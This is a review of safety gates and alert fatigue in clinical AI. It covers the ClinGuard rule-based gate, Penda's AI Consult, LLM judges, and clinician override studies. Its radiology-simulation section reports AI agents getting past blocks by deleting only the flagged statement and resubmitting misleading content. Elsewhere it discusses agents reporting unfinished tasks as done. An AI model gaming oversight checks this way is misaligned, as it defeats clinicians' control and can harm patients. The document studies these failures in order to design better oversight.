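# Alert fatigue and clinician overrides in safety gates on clinical AI

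## What safety gates on clinical AI do, and why their warnings get ignored

A safety gate is a check that a clinical action, such as a prescription or a referral, must pass before it goes ahead. Hospitals have run simple gates for more than twenty years in the software doctors use to enter orders. For example, when a doctor picks a drug, a warning appears if the patient's record lists an allergy to it. Some AI systems now propose treatment, and a gate checks the proposal before it reaches the patient. Others do the checking and interrupt a clinician who may be making a mistake. Both uses take time and attention from clinicians, who already dismiss most of the warnings from older software.

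### Gating the AI and gating the clinician

Suppose an AI agent (a program that can carry out tasks as well as write text) reads a hospital patient's latest kidney results and drafts a lower dose of one of the patient's drugs. The agent cannot change the order itself. Its draft goes to a safety gate, which checks it against the hospital's rules and the patient's record. The gate finds two conflicting kidney readings and holds the change until a pharmacist reviews it. The pharmacist can approve, correct or reject the new dose.

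*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a gate at Duke University. The AI agent can only propose actions, and a separate layer of fixed rules assigns each proposal one of four verdicts: approve, revise, veto or escalate. High-risk orders stay in draft until an authorised clinician signs them. Cases that the rules cannot settle go to a clinician, a pharmacist or a navigator (a staff member who helps patients move between services). The paper's worked example is finding patients a place in a nursing facility, and the team has tried the system only on past and synthetic records. The pharmacist's case above is therefore an illustration of the design rather than a case reported by a hospital.

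Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi use a gate on the clinician in daily practice. Their tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record in the background as the clinician fills it in, and a large language model returns a colour. Green shows as a tick. Yellow shows as a bell, which the clinician may open or leave alone. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, though they can still keep their original decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a red warning that helped a clinician spot an unnecessary antibiotic and take it off the prescription.

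That last choice would have been an override, which is a person's decision to act against the gate's verdict or the AI's advice. The meaning of an override depends on whose plan the gate stopped. A Penda clinician who overrides a red warning keeps their own plan, made with the patient in the room. A pharmacist who overrides a hold on an AI agent's draft lets through a machine's plan that other software flagged, for a patient the pharmacist may never have met. A pharmacist who refuses to sign a draft that the gate approved is also overriding the AI's advice. If a hospital counts all of these together, the total can't be interpreted.

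Some gates involve no person. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes an AI that interviews patients but must not give them individual medical advice. A guardrail agent screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice, with at most three attempts per turn. Such a gate requires no attention from clinicians while it runs. Alert fatigue and overrides become a problem once a gate has to interrupt someone for a decision.

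In Utah, physicians already check an AI's prescribing in ordinary care. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI service called Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Only the review of the first 250 is a gate in the strict sense, since a later check cannot stop a prescription that has already gone out. Of the 2,317 requests made from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600.

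In October 2026, Utah extended the approach by approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that may write a patient's first prescription for acne, subject to three stages of physician review.

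### The terms

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice, usually inside the electronic health record. The old allergy warning and AI Consult are both examples.

Safety gates can be soft stops or hard stops. A user can dismiss a soft stop alone, sometimes after giving a reason. A user cannot pass a hard stop at all, or can pass it only with a third party's approval. Penda's red pop-up is a soft stop, because a clinician who acknowledges it may carry on with the original plan. ClinGuard keeps a high-risk order in draft until a clinician signs it, which is a hard stop for the AI agent.

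Escalation means sending a named person or team a case to decide when the gate does not settle it. In the dosing example, the case goes to the pharmacist.

Shadow mode means running a gate on live cases and logging its verdicts without showing them to anyone or acting on them. It lets a hospital count how many warnings a gate would produce before any clinician sees one. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke in which every hospital unit would start in shadow mode.

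### Two opposite ways to fail

A safety gate achieves nothing if people dismiss its correct warnings. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety service, describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic. One large cause was that colleagues had told the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". Most warnings from order-entry software have no clinical consequence, and PSNet accepts that clinicians should usually ignore them. But people who have learned to click through useless warnings also click through vital ones.

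The opposite failure is to approve wrong AI output without reading it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, threatens any gate that relies on a person to sign off what an AI proposes. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, imagine a clinician early in her career who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations. Her approvals carry almost no information, because she would have approved nearly anything, yet on a dashboard she looks like a satisfied user. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that human review in general depends on attention and often leaves no record of the reviewer's reasons.

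In both failures, a busy person takes the quickest way past the screen, and what that does depends on the gate's design. The quickest click usually dismisses a warning that interrupts a clinician's own order, so the order goes ahead. If the gate instead holds an AI's draft for signature, that click usually approves the draft. When nobody opens the draft, the patient doesn't get the proposed change, which is harmful if the AI was right.

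A hospital cannot fix excessive overrides by encouraging uncritical acceptance, or the reverse. Staff who hear only that they override too much may start accepting bad advice, and their override rate (the share of warnings that users dismiss or act against) will then fall, which looks like an improvement.

### How often clinicians override medication alerts

Most of what researchers know about overrides comes from studies of medication alerts that run on fixed rules. A rule might fire whenever a doctor prescribes two particular drugs together or exceeds a set dose. These alerts are gates on the clinician, and nearly all are soft stops.

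*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%, the range people cite most often. The rates varied partly by the kind of alert, from 82% to 96.8% for dose warnings and from 46% to 95% for drug allergy warnings. The review's search for studies ended in spring 2019, years before language models reached clinics.

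Local choices about which alerts to show probably matter as well. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened their drug-interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Clinicians there overrode about 60% of 24,849 alerts. The *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered on the wards. Clinicians in those hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. The settings differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much, but clinicians seem unlikely to read three warnings per drug carefully.

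A 2025 preprint meta-analysis by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may interact. It estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73.0% to 86.7%. That interval describes the uncertainty about the average. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so a hospital's own rate could fall outside it.

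The review has other limits. Only 25 of the 44 studies reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts, so the pooled rate draws on at most 25. Only five looked at what happened to patients. The studies also did not define or measure fatigue in a common way, and their estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate ran from 3.2% to over 90%, a spread that reflects the methods more than the clinicians. Even so, the pooled rate is a useful correction to the claim in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) that override rates for drug-interaction alerts consistently exceed 90%. Many hospitals do report rates that high, but the average is lower and some hospitals are far below it.

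Alarms from bedside monitors should be counted separately from these figures. PSNet cites a hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, and discussions of alert fatigue often include such numbers. But a monitor alarm comes from a sensor on the patient, and staff respond by going to the bedside. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue for treating the two kinds of alert separately because they differ in the source of the signal, the response and who configures them.

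### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to warnings, caused by exposure to too many warnings or too many useless ones. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* similarly defines it as "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" with repeated exposure, and adds that fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. Both definitions describe a change in a person over time, whereas an override rate only measures how often clinicians dismiss alerts. Like many writers, Alruwaili and colleagues include high override rates in their definition of alert fatigue, so any alert that clinicians often dismiss counts as evidence of fatigue, whatever the reason they dismiss it.

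Two doctors can have the same override rate even if one catches every real danger and the other misses most of them. Suppose a gate issues 100 warnings, of which 10 point to a real danger. A perfectly alert doctor heeds those 10 and overrides the other 90, an override rate of 90%. A worn-out doctor who heeds 10 warnings at random has the same rate, but on average catches one real danger and misses nine.

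The proportions in this example are plausible. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) to be clinically relevant, although the study deliberately sampled drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. If the reviewers were right, a doctor who responded correctly every time would have overridden nearly 93% of these alerts.

An override rate that rises over the years is better evidence of fatigue, but it is still ambiguous because a growing number of poor alerts would also raise it. The allergy review cites two large academic medical centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

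The reasons clinicians enter for overrides also can't establish whether fatigue was the cause. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "will monitor", gave little insight into fatigue, and in the Saudi hospitals clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides.

Singh and colleagues, who work at the healthcare company Altitude, go further. They treat each override as information about the advice, the clinician or the setting, and call it exactly wrong to read overrides as system failure. They sort overrides into five types. The clinician may know something missing from the record, disagree on the merits, lack the time or staff to act, be following a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the advice. Their example of missing skill is a nurse practitioner who believes the recommendation is correct but refers the patient to a cardiologist because he has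 never started the recommended heart-failure drug on his own.

This list is a useful corrective to blaming every override on fatigue, but it goes too far by leaving out warnings that clinicians dismissed without reading, which should worry a hospital most. To tell these apart from warnings that clinicians considered and rejected, a reviewer has to check the patient's chart, and sometimes what happened next.

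### How far this carries over to AI gates

Direct evidence on AI gates is recent and limited. The Penda study, the most informative so far, compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had AI Consult.

The tool's history also shows that familiar problems recur when a language model generates the warnings. In early 2024, Penda's first version gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, but when Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, it found many in which clinicians had ignored correct, usable advice. Frequent interruptions are unlikely to explain this, since the clinicians had asked for the advice.

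The second version runs on every visit, and testers ran into the opposite problem. When the threshold for a warning was too low, clinicians could begin to ignore the alerts. A software fault also caused acknowledging a red warning to trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, so needless pop-ups kept appearing until engineers fixed it. Even the finished tool interrupted clinicians often, with an initial red verdict in 45% of visits early in the study and 35% by the end.

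AI gates may differ from the older alerts. A fixed rule shows the same text each time it detects the same drug interaction, so doctors soon learn how useful the warning is. AI Consult writes a rationale and a suggested action for the particular patient, which could make its warnings more relevant. It could also make a wrong warning more persuasive and harder to dismiss at a glance. The medication studies are not enough to estimate the size of either effect.

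There is even less evidence on gates for the AI itself. ClinGuard has not yet run in live care. *CareGuardAI* (2026), which describes guardrails for medical chatbots that talk to patients, reports results only from benchmark datasets and notes that its safety measures can add to clinical staff's workload. It is not yet known how much work they would add in a working hospital, or how soon reviewers would start approving drafts unread.

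## How a gate checks an AI's proposed action before it is carried out

In ClinGuard, the Duke design, the AI agent can only propose actions. It submits each proposal as a form with fixed fields instead of free text. The gate checks the form against rules that people write and update, and a separate program with narrow permissions carries out the proposals that pass. Wu and colleagues deliberately don't let the agent's output automatically change these rules, so that the checks don't drift towards approving whatever the agent tends to produce.

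### One proposal, step by step

In ClinGuard's worked example, a clinician orders a patient's discharge to a skilled nursing facility. ClinGuard takes a time-stamped copy of the relevant parts of the record, such as medications, recent lab results and discharge documents. The agent then drafts a packet of documents for possible facilities, and the gate checks the packet against that copy. A proposal fails the check if it relies on an out-of-date copy.

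The packet meets five checks, in this order:

1. Permissions: may the agent see this data and take this kind of action?
2. Evidence: does every claim point to a source?
3. Policy: does the proposal meet the hospital's and the insurer's requirements, and avoid what they prohibit?
4. Completeness: does the proposal contain everything needed to carry it out, and do its parts agree with one another?
5. Risk and ownership: how much harm could a mistake do, which named person is accountable, and who has to sign?

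Checking stops at the first failure. In the example, the packet fails the policy check because it lacks a Preadmission Screening and Resident Review (PASRR), which US rules require before some patients enter a nursing facility. ClinGuard returns a verdict of "revise" with the reason and an instruction to attach the form, and drafts a task for staff to complete the form.

The last check can treat two steps of the same job differently. If the hospital has allowed it, ClinGuard may send a complete packet without a signature, but a person must always confirm the choice of facility. In the example, one facility is closer to the patient's family, but nobody has verified that it can provide the care. The other can give intravenous antibiotics but is outside the insurer's network. A fixed rule can list these drawbacks but is a poor way to choose between them.

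### What each verdict costs the staff

An approval takes no staff time unless the action needs a signature, in which case someone has to read the proposal and sign it. A revision goes back to the agent and uses only computing time if the agent can fix the problem alone. The agent can't attach a form that nobody has filled in, so a person has to deal with the missing PASRR. A veto stops a prohibited action, and ClinGuard pairs it with an escalation because someone has to work out what the patient needs instead. When the gate escalates a case it could not settle, a reviewer must read enough of the record to decide.

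Automatic revision can reduce how many answers need a clinician's attention. In an earlier study from the same Duke group, *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) used a similar set of rule-based checks to screen five language models' answers to 200 synthetic clinical scenarios. When the gate blocked every violation, it stopped 10.5% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it sent the model a description of the violation and allowed up to two corrections, 99.5% of the answers passed and 0.5% went to a clinician.

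The saving depended heavily on the model. Qwen 7B, a much smaller one, often produced output too malformed to correct. Even with revision, the gate blocked or escalated 78.5% of its answers, though more detailed correction prompts reduced this to 48.5%. If a hospital uses a weak model to save money, its reviewers may therefore have to spend more time checking answers.

After a block, an AI agent may also remove what the gate detected without correcting the underlying error. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested gates in a simulated radiology department where AI agents wrote finding summaries, tumor board drafts and follow-up entries. The gates correctly blocked at least one action in 170 runs, but 41 of those runs (24%) still ended with a serious error. In some, the agent deleted only the statement that had triggered the block and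 resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

There is good reason to vary a gate's response with the risk. ClinGuard defaults to revision in low-risk administrative work, where a false alarm mostly wastes time and a missed error is usually easy to undo. In high-risk clinical work, it applies stricter checks, blocks sooner and sends the case to a more qualified reviewer. The earlier Duke gate allowed no second attempt when an agent used the wrong patient's identifier, because a wrong-patient action may be impossible to reverse.

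### Turning a clinical idea into a rule

Suppose a hospital forbids the transfer of patients who are hemodynamically unstable, which roughly means that their circulation is failing. A clinician recognises this from many signs at once, but a fixed rule needs numbers. ClinGuard's sample definition counts a patient as unstable if any of these is true:

- Mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, has stayed below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes.
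- The patient is receiving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.
- The latest lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, is 4 mmol/L or higher.

The rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can check it, but it is cruder than the idea it replaces. A patient whose pressure has been 60 for ten minutes does not yet meet the first condition, though few doctors would call that patient stable.

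If the record contains neither blood pressure readings nor vasopressor data, the result is "unknown" and the case goes to the attending physician. But if the blood pressure readings are missing and the record shows that no vasopressor was given, the result is not "unknown", and the patient passes unless the lactate is high. A hospital should close this gap before relying on the rule.

When the information exists only in written notes, ClinGuard can use a separate tool, such as a small language model, to read them and return an answer with a confidence score. Any answer that scores below 0.9, a provisional threshold, counts as unknown. Unresolved uncertainty can lead to a revision or an escalation, but never to approval.

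*DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes-screening system that instead treats a verdict of "uncertain" as a pass. The verdicts come from a language model that checks whether a claim follows from clinical guidelines. In a small test with 20 unsupported claims, the system missed four, three of them because the model was uncertain. Treating "uncertain" as a failure would have caught those three, but it would also have sent a person any sound claims that the model was unsure about.

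Kumar and Jha argue in *The Missing Layer* (2026) that this step, turning what people want into something a machine can check, is the least developed part of AI oversight. They point out that the field has no shared idea of what makes such a rule well designed. ClinGuard tests each rule before it may block anything. The rule must fire on cases it should catch, not fire on legitimate ones, and abstain when the data do not settle the question. These tests cover only the cases people think of, and a test case with no pressure readings would have exposed the gap above.

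### What the bench tests measured

To test the gate, Wu and colleagues planted faults in 200 proposals about synthetic patients and 100 based on de-identified hospital records. They made five faulty versions of each proposal: one removed a prerequisite, one cited a policy that does not exist, one skipped a required checkpoint, one used out-of-date patient data, and one reported a half-finished job as complete. A fault counted as intercepted only if the right check fired on the altered proposal and not on the original. The gate intercepted 91.1% of the 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% of the 500 in the hospital set.

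The gate caught 99% to 100% of four kinds of fault, but only 56.5% of missing prerequisites in the synthetic set and 37% in the hospital set, which lowered the average. Much of this shortfall arose because neither set of records contains PASRR forms. The prerequisite rule was therefore already firing on every original proposal, and the planted fault often added no new alarm for the test to count. The gate still changed its verdict from a revision to a block in 95% of the synthetic cases with a missing prerequisite and 91% of the hospital ones.

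The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the gate can detect a missing document. It does show the danger of requiring a document that the software can't see, since such a rule will fire for every patient. Wu and colleagues advise a hospital to find out which prerequisites its records reliably contain before it installs the gate.

Missing paperwork also affected a separate load test, whose data lacked screening forms, insurance records and contact details. The gate approved none of the 674 proposals. Most went through automatic revision, which fixed about two violations in each. Every proposal still ended in an escalation or a veto, so in a working hospital all 674 would have needed a person's attention. Only 20.5% of the escalations involved a hard block, and most came from less serious problems with the evidence for a claim.

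Under steady load, the checks took about a tenth of a second. This was under 1% of the total time, because the agent's language model needed around 25 seconds to write its proposal. In a simulated surge around shift changes, the checks' share rose to 4%. These figures cover only computing time and exclude any wait for a pharmacist, which could last an hour.

None of this shows a benefit in live care. The researchers derived the faults from the gate's own rules, so the results confirm that the rules fire when they should but not that they cover the errors agents actually make. Because no proposal was complete enough to approve, the tests also don't show how often the gate would delay good ones. ClinGuard cannot yet write to a commercial health record, and three of its five authors are inventors on a pending patent application for it.

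### Fixed rules or a language model as the checker

A language model can also check proposed actions, and it misses different errors than a rule-based checker does. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs from a simulated health record and planted a single error in each of 416 copies. A rule-based checker found 71% of the errors, a majority vote of six language models found 87%, and the two methods together found 97%.

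| Planted error | Found by fixed rules | Found by a majority of six language models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Required lab check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Lab result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Unfinished task reported as done | 100% | 90% |
| Lab value misreported | 70% | 35% |

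Fixed rules reliably catch only the errors they were written to cover. Ghafouri's checker tested things such as patient identity, doses and required lab checks, but apparently not whether a code matched the intended order. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that coded rules made the violations they covered impossible, without reducing the number of tasks that agents completed. But writing the rules is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that the earlier project had hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules in its written policy for a simulated health record, and uses AI to translate more of the policy automatically.

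Language models can check for more kinds of problems than fixed rules can, but they are less predictable. When Ghafouri repeated a sample of the judgments, 93.4% of the verdicts agreed, whereas a fixed rule always returns the same verdict for the same data. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, which the other five models all caught. Ghafouri also examined 40 cases that models had passed as safe. In nine, the model's explanation mentioned that a reported value contradicted the record.

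The evidence a model is given matters more than the wording of its instructions. Given only the agent's final answer, the six models wrongly flagged 56% of correct runs. When they also received the agent's actions and the record's actual responses, that rate fell to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and made misreported lab values harder to catch. A hospital that uses a model as a checker should therefore give it the record and probably leave out the agent's explanation. However, all of these models judged finished runs, while a gate has to decide before the action happens, when less evidence may exist.

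A gate that applies a fixed rule tends to raise false alarms over surface features. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system with a gate that checked drugs against the patient's condition whenever the system wrote a clinical document. When the developers extended the gate to every task, the system began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug, and its benchmark score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50 cases. They fixed the problem by limiting the gate to prescriptive documents, such as discharge handouts.

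A strict check can reject an answer whose text is right. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a model that correctly wrote that no device alarm was active but set the matching data field to "true". The test counted the answer as a failure, which is sensible if other software acts on the field.

Language models have more trouble with cases that are partly right. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), GPT-4o used a checklist to review cancer treatment advice, including 60 cases that the evidence only partly supported. It never chose "partly supported", instead rejecting 29 of the cases as unsupported and accepting 31 as fully supported. The paper counts all 60 as over-refusals, but the 31 acceptances were too lenient.

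### How often gates block correct actions

Few studies measure wrong blocks directly. *CareGuardAI* blocked only 0.2% to 1.3% of replies on its benchmarks, but that range includes correct blocks as well as wrong ones. Wrong blocks can't be counted in the earlier Duke study either, because its physician reviewer saw only the standard message that replaced each blocked answer.

The best recent figures come from the radiology simulation in which Eminovic and colleagues ran six AI agents through 91 cases under three levels of protection, or 546 runs per level. With basic permissions alone, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. Adding 11 fixed rules lowered this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a language model as a second checker lowered it to 13.2%.

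The gate also blocked many actions unnecessarily. Only 71 of the rules' 196 blocks (36%, the gate's positive predictive value) stopped a real error. Half of the unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any status claim that the designers had not written a check for. With the language model added, the gate made 595 blocks, of which 32% were justified. In one run, it unnecessarily blocked an agent's summary four times, and the agent never managed to save it.

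Unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, because agents could revise and try again. If every block had gone to a radiologist instead, the combined gate would have caused about three unnecessary interruptions for every four tasks. A more powerful checker, tried with two of the agents, blocked about half as many actions, but its blocks were no more likely to be right, and serious errors did not decrease.

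*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examines a gate on real patients' existing prescriptions, not on an AI's proposals. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a significant prescribing problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who had none (16.9%). This false-alarm rate covers only patients without a problem, so it is not comparable with the share of unnecessary blocks in the radiology study. Most warnings were correct because nearly three quarters of the patients had a real problem, and a larger share of the same model's warnings would be false in a healthier group. The model fully identified the problem in only 58.7% of the patients who had one.

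A gate can also pass an action that satisfies every rule but is clinically wrong. In one radiology case, an outside letter placed a collapsed lung on the left, while the department's own report placed it on the right. In cases with misleading information like this, 17.4% of runs still ended in a serious error under the strongest protection. In the earlier Duke study, the physician reviewed 30 answers that the gate had allowed and judged five potentially harmful, all involving faulty clinical reasoning. One reviewer and 30 answers are too few for a reliable rate. But the gate's rules don't cover whether an action is clinically right, so clinicians can't rely on its approval as a second medical opinion.

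## Choosing between a hard stop, a soft stop and a silent notice

A gate that detects a problem can respond with a hard stop, a soft stop or a silent notice, which is a message or icon that nobody has to open, such as Penda's yellow bell. Hard stops usually change behavior more than the other two, but they also do the most harm when the patient needed the blocked action. A hospital therefore has to choose the response separately for each type of hazard. Nearly all the evidence for that choice comes from alerts shown to clinicians, and very little comes from gates on an AI's proposals.

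### What hard stops achieve

In 2018, Powers and colleagues published a systematic review of 32 articles on hard stops, which they defined as stops that users could not get past on their own. According to TechTarget's summary of the review, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, some of these were required form fields. Such fields are a weaker barrier, since users can often get past them on their own by typing something.

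Of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered, 11 found an improvement, but only half of the studies that measured patients' health found one. The benefits included fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for low back pain.

Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew patient restraint orders, hard-stop and soft-stop reminders both worked better than none, and neither did better than the other. None of the four compared rates of adverse events, so they can't show which kind of stop is safer for patients.

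Some users worked around the blocks. When one hospital required clinicians to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, they avoided the template, and documentation did not improve. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered the stop. In a third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a required pain assessment even when it left contradictory records. A false entry can do more harm than a dismissed warning, because other staff and software may later rely on it.

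A hard stop also needs someone available to release it. *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports that a hard stop averted more than 90% of same-day duplicate laboratory orders at the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. The clinic's regional hospitals, which had no process for releasing a blocked order, used only soft stops. Many of their doctors might still write orders by hand and give them to a clerk, and a hard stop would have left the clerk unable to enter the order. *Approaches to developing and implementing a molecular diagnostics stewardship program* similarly warns that an alert seen only by staff who enter orders for someone else is unlikely to change the decision.

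### The warfarin trial

The best-known test of a hard stop is a randomized trial that Strom and colleagues published in 2010. It concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

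*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the design. From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either a new pop-up or the usual phone call. The pop-up blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians with such a need had to phone the pharmacy. Clinicians who wanted to start warfarin in a patient already on the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic first.

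The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians had one way to bypass it without a pharmacist, which was to enter that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection. They did so for only seven alerts.

The pop-up appeared 194 times. After 57% of these alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which was the response the researchers wanted. In the control group, the same was true of 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered the pop-up. After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the pop-up. The ten-minute limit may overstate the pop-up's benefit, since a pharmacist's phone call could take longer than that to work. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

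The university's ethics board had at first been so confident in the pop-up that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers checked for harm every month. Those checks found four patients whose treatment the pop-up had probably or definitely disrupted:

- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic to prevent an infection.
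- One patient waited one day for warfarin.
- Another waited three days for warfarin.

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four was harmed. The board still judged the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six of its planned seven months.

The interaction was real, and the pop-up fired when it was supposed to. But the rule checked only whether the two drugs overlapped, and some patients needed both, or needed one of them without delay. Alerts in the pop-up group involved 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had treatment delayed or missed. The pop-up's wording may have contributed, because it gave an urgent route for the antibiotic but none for warfarin, which two of the four patients were waiting for.

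Strom and Schinnar could not tell whether the pop-up did more good than harm, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review, found that studies of medication alerts in general usually measure benefits or harms but not both, which makes the net benefit hard to estimate.

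### When a delay does little harm

A hard stop on a laboratory test at five Michigan hospitals caused less trouble. The test looks for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhea but can also live harmlessly in the gut. If a patient has diarrhea from a laxative and also carries the bacterium, a positive test can lead to unnecessary treatment. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the hospitals blocked the test for patients who had been in hospital for more than three days and had recently received a laxative or similar drug. They also blocked it for infants and blocked some repeat tests. The medical director of infection prevention, or a deputy, could release an order after reviewing the case.

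Test orders fell by 28% and recorded hospital-onset infections fell by 58%. The drop in recorded infections probably overstates the benefit to patients, because hospitals record an infection whenever a test is positive. Fewer tests therefore mean fewer recorded infections, even if just as many patients are ill.

Reviewers overrode the stop for 289 orders, and the laboratory ran 248 of those tests, of which 26 were positive. About one in ten of the tests run therefore led to treatment that a stop without an override would have delayed or prevented. Shallal and colleagues reported no harm from delayed testing, but they did not know how often the stop had fired, so they could not count the doctors who gave up without requesting an override.

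This block had two advantages over the one on warfarin. Doctors could usually stop the laxative and see whether the diarrhea cleared up, and those who could not wait had a specialist to call.

### Whether a silent notice is enough

Clinicians like silent notices because they don't interrupt, but people often miss them. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared a silent notice with a pop-up in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. When the estimate was at least 2%, the software randomly assigned the visit to a pop-up or to a line in the patient summary that read "elevated suicide risk score".

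Clinicians chose to assess suicide risk in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up and 4% of the 307 with only the silent notice. Only 63 of the 121 decisions to assess after a pop-up led to a documented assessment, so the documented rate was 22% with the pop-up, against 4% with the silent notice. The same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits the previous year, when they had neither alert. The silent notice therefore seems to have achieved little or nothing. No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt within 30 days, so the trial can't show whether the extra assessments protected anyone.

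This is closer to an AI gate than the medication studies are, because a model trained on patient data triggered the warnings. The warnings were also fairly mild, since they requested a conversation and didn't block anything.

A small usability study, *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, suggests why silent notices fail. Seven of its 12 clinicians did not quickly notice the silent version and needed someone to point it out. Many said they sometimes put such notices off and then forgot them. Some still preferred the silent version because it fitted their work better, so a hospital that relies on staff preference may end up with a notice that staff rarely see.

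A pop-up can interrupt clinicians only briefly. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a before-and-after study from 2026, tested a pop-up for patients with bacterial sinusitis. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. In the "before" period, the alert ran unseen in the background, so the study compares a pop-up with no warning rather than with a silent notice. Letting clinicians postpone a pop-up may not save time. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians spent as long overall postponing an alert as completing it, partly because postponed alerts came back.

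*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, reports better prescribing in all four studies that used only silent notices, compared with eight of 12 randomized trials of interruptive alerts. Weaker methods probably account for some of this difference, because none of the four studies was randomized, and before-and-after studies of interruptive alerts also had a higher success rate than the randomized trials.

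### Improving a soft stop before hardening it

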